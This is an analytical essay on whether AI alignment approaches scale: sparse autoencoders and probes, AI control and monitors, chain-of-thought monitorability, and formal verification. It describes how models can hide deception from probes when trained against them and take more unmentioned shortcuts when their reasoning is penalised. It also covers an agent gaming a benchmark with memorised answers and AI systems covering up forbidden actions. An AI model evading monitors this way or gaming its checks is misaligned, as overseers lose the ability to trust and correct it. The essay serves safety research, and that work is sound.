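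All four designs reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations, which would normally count as a good result, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each input, recovered 43%. Comparing reconstruction scores therefore wouldn't have shown which design recovered the most true directions.

The designs found the most common features and missed most of the rare ones. This is a serious weakness for safety work because a model might plan to deceive its developers in only a tiny fraction of its conversations, so the features involved could be among those an SAE is most likely to miss.

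Korznikov and colleagues then turned to real language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which they had fixed one part at random values, or kept it close to them:

| Test | Ordinary SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How easy the features are to interpret, as scored by AI | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
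| Making targeted changes to a model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The experiment shows that an SAE can score well on the standard tests without having learned its directions properly, so those scores can't establish that the explanations are true. It doesn't show that SAE features are meaningless. In one of the partly random versions, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). That still allows a learned component of up to 0.6 of the direction's length, and the encoder could learn freely.

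Researchers often pick features at random and report the percentage they can interpret, but this average can also mislead. If 99% are interpretable but the other 1% are active in nearly every sentence, the average is high even though much of the model's activity remains unexplained. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest giving more weight to features that are active more often.

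### Detecting harmful intent

An imperfect tool can still be useful if it does some job better than the alternatives. For detecting a known concept, the standard alternative is a linear probe, which computes one weighted sum of the numbers in an activation:

score = w·x + b

Researchers train a probe on examples labelled for a concept, and a high score means the concept is probably present. A probe takes little compute to run and doesn't require a theory of how the model stores concepts.

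In 2025 Smith and colleagues tested whether SAEs could improve the detection of harmful requests. They expected a probe that used only a few meaningful SAE features to avoid fitting accidental patterns in the training data and so work better on new data. Some harmful prompts used jailbreaks, which disguise a request so that the model will answer it. Some harmless prompts looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction. They trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 from other datasets, which had different jailbreaks and different kinds of harmless prompts that looked harmful.

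- The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new data.
- A probe that used a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data.
- A probe that used about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on new ones.
- Retraining the SAE on chat data closed about half the gap to the linear probe.

Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on activations reconstructed by the SAE. It did much worse on new data than a probe trained on the original activations, so the SAE was probably discarding information needed for the task. They couldn't tell whether the SAE had missed a concept of harmful intent or the model had no such single concept.

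Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) got similar results on 113 datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, which makes it less likely that the single task was just a bad choice for SAEs. They looked for conditions in which SAEs should have had an advantage, but SAE probes brought no meaningful improvement when there were few training examples, when one class was much rarer than the other, or when some of the labels were wrong. On eight further datasets, where the test examples differed from the training ones, SAE probes often did worse than a simple probe. SAE probes that combined information from every word in a text seemed to win on 19.6% of datasets, but that share fell to 8.7% when the researchers let the simple probes do the same.

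Templeton and colleagues reported the opposite in 2024, but for steering a model. They built simple directions from the same few examples they had used to find a feature, and most of those directions failed to change the model's behaviour as intended. SAE features may therefore have an advantage in steering when researchers have hardly any examples. For detection, Kantamneni and colleagues tried training sets with as few as two examples and still found no consistent benefit from SAE features.

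### What SAEs are good for

Researchers can only use a linear probe to look for something they have already thought of. SAEs are better for noticing the unexpected. Smith and colleagues used one to discover that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in irrelevant ways, such as whether they ended in brackets, and cleaned the data. The cleaning may have helped the linear probe perform best, because the probe could otherwise have learned those patterns. Kantamneni and colleagues used an SAE to find ungrammatical sentences that were labelled as correct in a well-known dataset. They later found the same errors with simple probes, but the SAE had made them much easier to spot.

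According to Google DeepMind's interpretability team, SAEs have also helped researchers find that models represent whether they can recall facts about a person or thing, that they sometimes plan ahead, and that one model had a hidden goal, which other researchers had put there as a test. These are real successes, but an SAE that misses rare features can't show that a model has no other hidden goals.

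### Turning activations into sentences

The strongest results from 2026 come from a different tool. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses two copies of the model under study. One turns an activation into a short description in ordinary language, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. The idea is that the description must contain what was in the activation for the second copy to rebuild it.

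Anthropic used this tool before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model had apparently recognised a test without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues supported these findings with independent methods. In another experiment, AI agents had to work out what was wrong with a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents with the new tool did better than agents with other methods, and could succeed even without seeing the data that caused the problem.

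This is better evidence of usefulness than any that SAEs produced on detection tasks, because the method was compared with other ways of doing a real auditing job. The method also removes some of the labelling work. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that the output of older tools such as SAEs still needs interpretation, whereas the new method produces sentences that anyone can read.

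A readable sentence can still be false, however, and nothing in the training directly rewards truth. Dubach points out in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* that the descriptions can contain false claims and vary with the layer under study. He also reports that they mentioned being tested on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, but in under 1% of real conversations. The low rate in real conversations suggests that the tool doesn't produce such mentions indiscriminately. But ordinary chats differ from coding problems in many ways, so the comparison can't show how many of the benchmark mentions are correct.

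Because the tool consists of copies of the model, it should become more capable as the model does, unlike a fixed probe. But the copies describing a misaligned model's thoughts might share its blind spots or its reasons to hide something. An auditor would want the method tested on models that researchers had trained to conceal a goal from this kind of tool.

New interpretability tools keep appearing, and each needs its own audit, because evidence that SAEs run on large models does not show whether another tool's explanations are true. Anthropic, for example, introduced the "J-lens" in July 2026. In *What Anthropic's J-space research means for the future of AI*, Bergmann (2026) traces the tool to an analogy between some of Claude's internal activity and a theory of conscious thought.

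### Useful tools or full understanding

Researchers disagree about how well SAEs have worked. In December 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind gave up the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks and turned to proxy tasks. The team had spent much of 2024 improving how accurately SAEs rebuild activations, but felt this had taught it little about whether SAEs were useful. It learned more from tasks such as detecting harmful intent, where it would be clear if a method failed.

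Nanda's team also argues that partial understanding is often enough. Anthropic's researchers didn't know how Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked when they suppressed its awareness of being tested, and the most effective pattern they used came from a single pair of prompts, not from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Full understanding looks much further off. Networks can compensate when researchers disable a part, which makes it hard to learn what the part was doing, and there is no sign that the errors in SAE reconstructions will disappear.

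Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defends full understanding as a goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). His main argument is that, as models scale, people who have only seen a safety method work can't tell when it will stop, but knowing why it works helps them predict which changes will break it. He compares working without that understanding to fixing software by changing settings at random until the fault disappears.

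Gao also thinks progress is measurable. In 2022 researchers explained one simple behaviour of a language model with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads (parts that move information between words), each with 64 channels, or over 1,500 in total. Gao and his colleagues can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but they did this in new models they trained to be easy to understand. His next target is an interpretable version of GPT-1, the language model OpenAI released in 2018. He accepts that this approach can't scale to the most capable models, but hopes that lessons from small models will make larger ones easier to understand.

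One commenter objected that full understanding is impossible even in principle, because answering any question about a model with certainty would require showing that no hidden structure anywhere in it changes the answer. The commenter couldn't see how aiming only for a well-supported answer differed from the pragmatic approach. Another commenter thought ambitious research might pay off, but perhaps only after ten years and a lot of work by AI.

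Gao is right that a record of useful results doesn't show where a tool will stop working. But any bounded claim has this problem, and the pragmatic researchers can at least keep testing their tools on each new model. Gao's approach hasn't yet reached the models for which people most need a warning.

Anthropic's team, which did more than any other to popularise SAEs, has since moved in the same direction as Nanda's. In December 2026, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so developers need other ways to monitor them. Another is that AI systems have carried out real cyberattacks and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what led to this.

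### Christiano's bet

Paul Christiano's research at ARC aims to find explanations automatically, use them to predict how a model will behave in new situations, and use those predictions to train better models. An explanation passes if its predictions are accurate, so nobody has to read millions of features.

The plan depends on two assumptions. One is that every regular pattern in a computation has an explanation. For example, if simulated billiard balls keep gathering on one side of the table, someone can eventually work out why from the rules of the simulation. Christiano thinks this is very likely true of neural networks too. Today, he has to run a model and count to find out how often it solves a certain kind of mathematics problem. With a good explanation, he could calculate the rate from how the model works.

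Training finds useful behaviours by making a huge number of small adjustments to a network. Christiano's riskier assumption is that a similar search can find the explanations without using much more computation. His evidence comes mostly from the history of mathematics, in which people have discovered and explained thousands of patterns by hand. He gives this assumption less than even odds.

ARC's bet is a clear scaling claim because it compares the growth in compute needed to explain a model with the growth in compute needed to train it. The bet fails if, as models get larger, explaining a model comes to take many times more compute than training it. Results from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are discouraging because of how much compute Templeton and colleagues estimated it would take to find every feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. These results aren't decisive, because ARC hopes to use a different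 kind of search and doesn't need a list of readable features.

Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He estimates that its work over the next few years would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent, for instance from 20% to 19.6%. These are guesses by the person running the project, but they are unusually modest. He also says that if the bet is wrong, there is a good chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months, whereas few alignment programmes give any such timeframe.

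### Does it get harder to read a more capable model?

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger argues that interpretability has an advantage over every method that judges behaviour. A more capable model can act aligned more convincingly during a test, but it isn't clear that it also gets better at not thinking about the test while doing so. Hubinger therefore sees no fundamental reason why overseeing a model's cognition must become harder with scale.

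The results from Claude Opus 4.6 fit this argument, since the tool found signs of evaluation awareness that didn't appear in the model's words. But a given tool can fail to read something that a model represents. Templeton and colleagues suspect that large models spread many features across several layers, where an SAE trained on one layer can't properly interpret them. Manek's probes for evaluation awareness were also less accurate in larger Gemma 2 models. The larger models may have been less aware of tests, or the same probe may have been worse at detecting their awareness, and the probe's score alone can't distinguish the two.

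Training pressure is a bigger difficulty. Suppose developers find a direction in a model's activations that signals deception, and penalise the model during training whenever the signal appears. The model can avoid the penalty by representing deception in another way while still deceiving people, just as it can avoid a penalty on behaviour by hiding the behaviour. In a layer with 4,096 numbers, a linear probe reads one direction and ignores 4,095 others at right angles to it. Becoming honest and changing the direction both avoid the penalty, and small experiments have produced models that keep a behaviour after a probe stops detecting it.

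Developers can create this pressure without training on the signal directly. Suppose a detector misses 10% of misaligned models, and a developer whose training always produces misaligned models keeps changing the training method until a model passes. After seven independent attempts, the chance that a misaligned model has passed is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%. A commenter on Gao's post argues that choosing between methods by their effect on a signal makes the signal unreliable more slowly than training against it does, but that both encourage concealment. Dubach has a similar worry about rewarding models for harmless-looking descriptions of their activations.

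Another commenter suggests that a very capable AI could encrypt its thoughts. This is speculative, and a model would be unlikely to do it unless training rewarded concealment or the model already had a goal that concealment served. Understanding models better might also help, because developers who know why a signal appears can fix the cause instead of penalising the signal, though nobody has shown that this works on a large model.

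Hubinger's claim is therefore plausible as long as developers use interpretability only to observe models. It is much less secure once they act on what they see, as he wants them to do by monitoring for misalignment during training and using the results to improve the training. A sensible precaution is to keep at least one detector out of every training and selection decision and use it only for a final check. If the model fails that check and the developer tries again, that detector also starts to lose its value.

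Hubinger also proposes a good test of his own argument, in which researchers build models whose misalignment only interpretability can reveal and then see whether they can detect and fix it. To test the claim about scale, they would have to repeat this on models of several sizes, with and without training against the detector.

### Verdicts on interpretability

| What "scales" means | Claim | Verdict |
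|---|---|---|
| The tool runs | SAEs can extract readable features from large commercial models | Held within the tested range |
| The tool runs | SAEs can find all of a large model's features at a practical cost | Failed, by Templeton and colleagues' own estimate in 2024 |
| The explanations are true | Good scores on the standard tests show that an SAE has found a model's real concepts | Failed |
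| The explanations are true | Some readings of frontier models agree with independent evidence | Held within the tested range, up to Claude Opus 4.6 |
| The explanations are true | Readings stay reliable in frontier models that train against them | Untested |
| The explanations help | SAE probes detect known concepts better than simple probes do | Failed |
| The explanations help | Interpretability helps auditors find problems in current models | Held within the tested range |
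| The explanations help | Overseeing a model's cognition gets no harder as the model becomes more capable | Untested |
| The explanations help | Developers can find explanations for about the cost of training, and use them to align models | Untested |

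## Control

Interpretability can suggest that a model is misaligned, but it can't make the model harmless, and developers may never be sure the finding is correct. Control uses safeguards meant to let people use an AI while they are still unsure whether to trust it.

Supporters of control claim that it works over a limited range of capabilities. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger describes the aim as making it as difficult as possible for a misaligned model to sabotage alignment research, so that developers can still get useful research out of it "at least for some range of capabilities". Like Shah and colleagues, he treats control as a "second layer of defense". The claim fails if the AI causes serious harm within that range, or if the safeguards make its work not worth having.

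### Where supporters expect it to stop

Unusually, control's own supporters say it has an upper limit. In the comments on John Wentworth's critique, *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), one supporter quoted their position. They expect it to be impossible to keep "wildly superintelligent" AIs safe without alignment or some other method that looks beyond the AI's outward behaviour. Control works only if the strongest AI is not much more capable than the people and weaker AIs that developers trust.

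Christiano's limit is the point at which people with untrusted advice can't recognise malicious behaviour even if someone points it out. People will stop noticing such behaviour unaided much earlier, but they can still do useful checks as long as they can judge what an AI assistant shows them.

People probably won't lose the ability to tell sabotage from honest work all at once. Suppose assistants flag 1,000 pieces of work, of which ten are sabotage. A reviewer who judges 99% of cases correctly will let almost no sabotage through and reject about ten honest pieces. A reviewer who is right 70% of the time will let through about three acts of sabotage and reject about 297 honest pieces. The developer could reject everything the assistants flag, but would then lose 990 pieces of good work. As reviewers become less accurate, developers have to accept more risk or less useful work.

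The limit also depends on the task. People may be able to check a proof line by line long after they can no longer judge a research strategy, so the same model could be safe to use for writing proofs but not for planning research.

Supporters are vague about how capable an AI can be before control stops working, and the two estimates here are too imprecise to be proven wrong. Buck Shlegeris, one of control's main proponents, thinks its techniques probably reduce risk from models that are "moderately superintelligent", and adds "whatever that means". Another commenter doubts that control stops working between weak general AI and an AI as brilliant as the mathematician John von Neumann, but expects developers to get less out of the stronger one.

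### What a bounded claim needs

Developers can rely on a method with a limit only if they can measure how close they are to the limit, get a warning before they reach it, and switch to another method afterwards.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions and other evidence. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood. Developers could measure these limits directly by testing reviewers on a mixture of sound and sabotaged work. They would point out the suspicious part of each piece, add advice that is sometimes wrong, and record how often the reviewers judge correctly. If the score fell with each generation of models, the reviewers would be getting closer to their limit. But people have to plant the sabotage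 and can only plant kinds they understand, so the test would probably overestimate how well reviewers could cope with a more capable AI.

Hubinger suggests testing models on records of real work inside AI companies, which would make the results more realistic. He expects models to recognise even these tests eventually, because the records come from the past and new work always differs from them, but better tests would delay this.

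Developers need indicators that change before anything serious goes wrong. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes a set for chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other AIs read the reasoning that a model writes down as it works. The paper describes five conditions, in sequence, that must all hold for this monitoring to work, and gives an indicator for each. If several indicators show a problem at once, the earliest broken condition in the sequence shows where monitoring first failed. Every failure described in the literature that the paper reviews breaks at least one of the five conditions, but a new kind of failure might not show up on any indicator.

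The hardest part of control is handing safety research over to AIs. In the discussion of Wentworth's post, a supporter of control describes an exit plan much like Leike's, which is to build AIs that can replace all human safety researchers but aren't superintelligent. The supporter doubts that this needs entirely new research agendas. But developers would have to establish that these AIs are trustworthy, which they can't do for the AIs that control is designed for. Control only gives them more time to solve that problem.

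### Does control address the wrong systems?

Wentworth accepts that control might work on early systems but thinks most of the danger comes from later ones. Control targets scheming, in which an AI deliberately deceives its developers. In his view, the likelier disaster involves no deception:

1. A company builds an AI that can speed up research, and asks it how to align a superintelligence.
2. The AI produces "slop", work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong.
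3. Nobody can test the answer safely, because that would require building the superintelligence.
4. The company believes it has solved the problem and goes ahead.

Safeguards against sabotage wouldn't help here, because the AI isn't trying to sabotage anything. One commenter asked whether developers could judge such an AI by its work on problems with checkable answers. Wentworth replied that it could make breakthroughs in other fields and still produce slop about alignment, where evaluators can't check its work properly.

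Shlegeris called the post a reasonable account of control's main limitations, but it didn't convince him that control should get less than, say, 20% of all safety research effort. He thought it was clearly worthwhile to prevent an early AI from escaping or sabotaging research on a massive scale. He counts getting useful research out of a scheming AI as part of control, but sees getting good research out of an AI that isn't scheming as a separate problem, so he doesn't claim that control would prevent Wentworth's disaster.

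About eight months later, Wentworth wrote that he and Shlegeris had found the source of their disagreement but hadn't debated it. Wentworth expects scheming in early systems to be unlikely, or easy to fix compared with other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite.

A commenter tried to settle the matter with invented numbers. People have to survive both the early systems and the later ones, and can spend an extra billion dollars on either problem:

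| Extra spending | Risk from early AI | Risk from later AI | Chance of surviving both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 99% | 0.90% |
| Control | 5% | 99% | 0.95% |
| Alignment | 10% | 98% | 1.80% |

The commenter concluded that both were worth funding. On these figures, though, money spent on alignment does 18 times as much good as money spent on control. If the later risk were 30% instead of 99%, halving the early risk would raise the chance of survival from 63% to 66.5%, which is 70 times the gain in the table. The value of control therefore depends heavily on the size of the later risk, which control doesn't directly address.

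The calculation also treats the two risks as independent. Supporters of control would dispute that, because they want early AIs to do research that makes later ones safer. A commenter suggested that AIs at an intermediate level might also produce convincing evidence that racing to superintelligence is dangerous, which might lead people to slow down. Someone else pointed out that control could instead make people less cautious by preventing the small disasters that would have alarmed them.

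Another objection is that companies will use controlled AIs to speed up the race to superintelligence as much as they use them for safety, so control needs to be combined with a pause. Shlegeris answered that this applies to almost any safety plan without a pause, and that control isn't meant to be a complete plan. This is a fair defence of the research, but it also means that a company can't answer Wentworth by showing that its safeguards work, because research can be free of sabotage and still be wrong.

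### Reading a model's reasoning

Control is limited by what its monitors can observe. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers typically have one advanced AI review another's actions and written reasoning, or chain of thought. A bad plan may appear in the chain of thought before any harm is done.

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called monitoring a model's written reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity". They acknowledged that some misbehaviour would go unnoticed, and asked developers to consider how their decisions might affect monitorability. Hubinger thinks that once models no longer need to write their plans down, developers who depend on reading those plans are relying on "an accident of generalization".

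In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little control over what they wrote in their reasoning, which was reassuring for a while. But Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro already had very strong control, which nobody knew when Google released it because the benchmark didn't yet exist.

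In May, AISI published a study of how oversight might weaken, drawing on interviews with 25 experts (introduced in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*). By December, AISI's tests of new models showed that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*).

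The clearest trend is that models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, the hardest mathematics problems that earlier models could solve this way would take a strong student about six minutes, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take about 40 minutes. Newer models were also better at following instructions about what to leave out of their reasoning, although they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI had no data on how often this happens in ordinary use. It still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

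OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, helps explain the trend. Models get better at unwritten reasoning as pre-training makes them better at predicting text, and some changes to their architecture also improve it. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over what appears in its written reasoning. Wang and colleagues call their two measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they scale.

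Architecture might explain the size of the jump from six minutes to 40. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) mentions reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which can run the same layers several times before it writes the next word. If so, a forecast based on earlier models would have missed the jump. The post recommends that every leading company follow OpenAI in publishing how its models' unwritten reasoning changes as their text prediction improves. This could give early warning, because developers can measure text prediction during pre-training, long before anyone uses the model.

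### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Developers can also damage this evidence by mistake. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning. Cheng quotes the results from Google's accompanying safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

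If there were 100 shortcuts at the start and the total rose by the same 26%, the number the model mentioned would fall from 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention would rise from 11 to 46. Someone who read only the reasoning would think that shortcuts had fallen by about 10%, even though the total had risen by 26%.

This was a small run that wasn't part of any released model, so it can't show how the effect changes with scale. In a similar Google run where the training process couldn't see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty was the likely cause of the effect. Google cites the case as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

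Developers can avoid accidentally penalizing a model's reasoning, but that may not be enough to keep it readable. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several other ways that reasoning can become unreadable. For example, the same model writes both the reasoning and the graded answer, so training on one can change the other. Developers also can't easily avoid the effect of better pre-training on readability, because they rely on it to make models more capable.

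Readable reasoning could also become too long to use. Wentworth imagines a future model whose written thoughts resemble the records of an entire society. Nobody could read them all, and spot checks would miss the context. The words might reveal little about what the whole system was doing, just as a charity can talk constantly about reducing poverty but achieve something else.

### Verdicts on control

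Both sides accept that control stops working above some level of capability, but nobody can yet say where that limit is. The limit can also move, because if monitors lose access to a model's reasoning and nothing replaces it, they may fail at a level of capability they could previously handle. A test showing that the limit is safely above today's models would therefore need repeating whenever developers changed how a model reasons, even if the model had become no more capable.

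| Part of the claim | Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The range | Developers can get useful work from imperfectly aligned models without a catastrophe | Held within the tested range, up to December 2026, though the safeguards may deserve little of the credit |
| The range | Control keeps working on moderately superintelligent models | Untested |
| The evidence | A model's written reasoning stays as informative as its capability grows | Failed on the available measures, though monitors can still use it |
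| The limit | Developers can locate the limit before they reach it | Untested, because nobody has an agreed measure of it |
| The handover | Trustworthy AIs will be ready to take over safety research before control stops working | Untested |

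## Formal verification

Control stops working when people can no longer recognise sabotage, even with help. Formal verification could avoid this limit, because a simple program checks the AI's proof and nobody has to follow the AI's reasoning. In theory, it therefore has the strongest argument of any alignment programme for continuing to work as capabilities grow.

### Why it doesn't matter who wrote the proof

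A machine-checkable proof is a list of steps, each of which follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. The checker goes through the list and confirms every step. Suppose a bank's software handles withdrawals like this:

*If the amount is no more than the balance, subtract it. Otherwise, do nothing.*

The bank wants a proof that an account starting at zero or more never falls below zero. A withdrawal either subtracts an amount no larger than the balance, which leaves at least zero, or does nothing, which leaves the balance unchanged. The proof covers every possible withdrawal, while tests cover only the ones somebody tries. The agent in *SpecBench* that submitted a table of memorised test answers instead of a compiler couldn't have proved that its table worked for every program.

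A longer proof takes longer to check, but a given proof takes the same time to check whether a student or a superintelligence wrote it. The checker can stay as it is while the AI improves, so Garrabrant's worry about relative scale mostly disappears. A more capable AI might find a bug in the checker, so designers keep the part that people must trust very small. The theorem behind debate is also a formal guarantee, but it depends on the debaters playing well and the judge getting the last step right.

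In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) base a whole safety plan on the fact that no AI, however intelligent, can prove something false. People could therefore require even an AI they don't understand to prove that each action it recommends is safe, and refuse to act without the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that no other path guarantees safe, controlled AI at or above human level.

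Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out the three parts that such a guarantee needs:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states a property that the system must have.
- A verifier produces a proof, or a comparable quantitative assurance, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

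In the bank example, the world model describes how a computer runs the program, and the specification is that the balance never falls below zero. Dalrymple and colleagues say the world model must include every future effect that matters to the specification. It doesn't have to be complete, but it should err on the side of caution where it leaves out detail.

The scaling claim is that the guarantee holds no matter how capable the AI is. The claim fails if a system with a valid proof causes the kind of harm that people wanted the proof to rule out.

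### Proving things about the network

Developers could try to prove that the AI itself will never respond dangerously to a certain kind of input. The computation required can grow extremely fast.

Many networks are built from units that add up their inputs and output the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. A unit that computes 2x − 1 is always on if x lies between 0.6 and 1, because its total is positive. If x can be anything from 0 to 1, the unit could be on or off, and a proof has to cover both cases. Each undecided unit can double the number of cases, so 50 of them can produce 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. A computer that ruled out a billion cases a second would need 13 days for 50 such units and more than 36 years for 60.

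Verification tools avoid most of this work by calculating rough limits on what the network could output, which can rule out a huge number of cases at once. They split the problem into separate cases only where those limits are too loose. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how far this approach has come. These are some of the networks in the competition:

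| Network | Parameters | What the tools try to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Small changes to the numbers that represent a sentence don't change its class |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The advice to turn satisfies up to ten safety properties |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Tiny changes to a picture's pixels don't change its label |
| Image generators | 500,000–68 million | A generated picture shows a vehicle at roughly the requested distance |
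| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | Changes to between one and all 150,528 pixel values don't change the label |

The best tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 and found a counterexample in 1,182. A problem set got into the main track only if at least half of the participants voted for it, so the percentage doesn't describe networks in general.

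Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) counted eight teams in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The 2026 competition had eleven, but the largest network in the competition still comes from a 2022 problem set and has less than 1/500 as many parameters as the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, are particularly hard to verify, so the people who proposed a transformer problem set made its networks unusually small.

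Factors other than network size also matter. One set of experiments compared three image classifiers with wider versions of the same design, using the best tool and a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. Widening the network raised the share of problems the tool didn't finish from 6.6% to 14.3% in one comparison and from 2.4% to 4.0% in another, but made no real difference in the third.

A bigger problem for alignment is that these tools prove conditions on inputs and outputs, and nobody knows how to write "this model won't deceive its users" as such a condition. The sentence classifier comes closest to a chatbot, since one of its tasks is to recognise when somebody asks whether they are talking to a machine. A separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the proof covers a small region around the numbers for known sentences and their rewordings. It doesn't cover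 the language model, or a new wording that lands outside the region.

Eight of the 13 tools also gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The best tool did so once. The organisers hope to eventually require a checkable proof whenever a tool reports that a property holds. Until then, people who rely on these results often have to trust the whole tool, which is much larger than a proof checker.

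Researchers could extract what a network has learned into ordinary code and verify the code instead of the network. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes an automated process that analyzed a network trained to add numbers and produced Python code that does the same job. His team then proved that the code adds any numbers correctly, including ones outside the training data. He calls this a toy example. Doing the same for a large language model would require a complete account of what the model has learned, which interpretability researchers are far from producing.

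### Proving things about the AI's work

Proving something about what a network produces is usually far easier than proving something about the network itself. If an AI writes a program, the effort the proof takes depends on the program and the property being proved, not on the size of the AI.

Formal verification has worked on real systems. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* cites HACMS, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, which put formally verified software on machines including a manned helicopter. The verified parts withstood sustained attacks by red teams. But the method required so much manual work by experts that it scaled poorly. Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to make this work increasingly routine, and their plan depends on that.

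Evidence from 2026 strongly supports the claim that formal verification keeps working as AI capabilities grow. On 6 October, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results produced by an AI, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximations is as hard as some of the hardest problems in computer science. Lean, a proof checker, can check a version of the proof. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes that hardly anyone had understood any of the new proofs a day after their release. People could therefore rely on the theorem before they understood the argument for it, as an overseer of a superhuman AI would need to do.

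Formal verification applies only to results with a formal proof. According to the notes to OpenAI's collection, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

Progress on software matters more for safety. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) puts the total length of the proofs at 180 million lines, or about 1.5 million per library. Nobody has to read the proofs, which are too long for a person to get through.

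*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof that covers everything a Linux process does while it runs a single program on an ordinary PC processor. The security company Zellic and its partner V12 worked on the finished machine code, so the proof still holds if the compiler that produced the code has bugs. They used leading AI models guided by experts.

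AI can also build the tools. Two researchers made Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8. It was the runner-up in the neural-network competition and settled 3,108 problems with no recorded wrong answers.

Although the cost of formalisation has clearly fallen, estimates of the total saving are much weaker evidence. Thakker (2026), in *Lean 4 Formal Proofs*, says that the cost has fallen about 10,000-fold, because OpenAI formalised a major proof in 17 hours and people used to need 40 hours for each textbook page. This appears to compare an AI's running time with human labour, and it leaves out the cost of computing.

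### A valid proof of the wrong thing

A proof checker confirms that a statement follows from its assumptions, but people still have to decide whether it is the statement they wanted. Even mathematicians have this problem. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a result about hard computing problems. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) discusses the result and notes that people need to check what a proof formally states, even when a machine has checked the proof. For instance, if someone mistakenly defines a type of object that cannot exist, every claim about "all" objects of that type is true but useless.

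The bank's software has a similar flaw. A customer with £50 could ask to withdraw −£100. That amount is less than £50, so the program subtracts it, and the balance rises to £150. The account never falls below zero, as the bank proved, but customers can create money.

The bank can fix this by requiring withdrawals to be positive, but only if somebody thinks of it. A weak AI agent managing the account might never try a negative amount, but a stronger one looking for ways to increase the balance probably would. The gap in the specification therefore becomes more dangerous as the agent improves, even though the proof is still valid.

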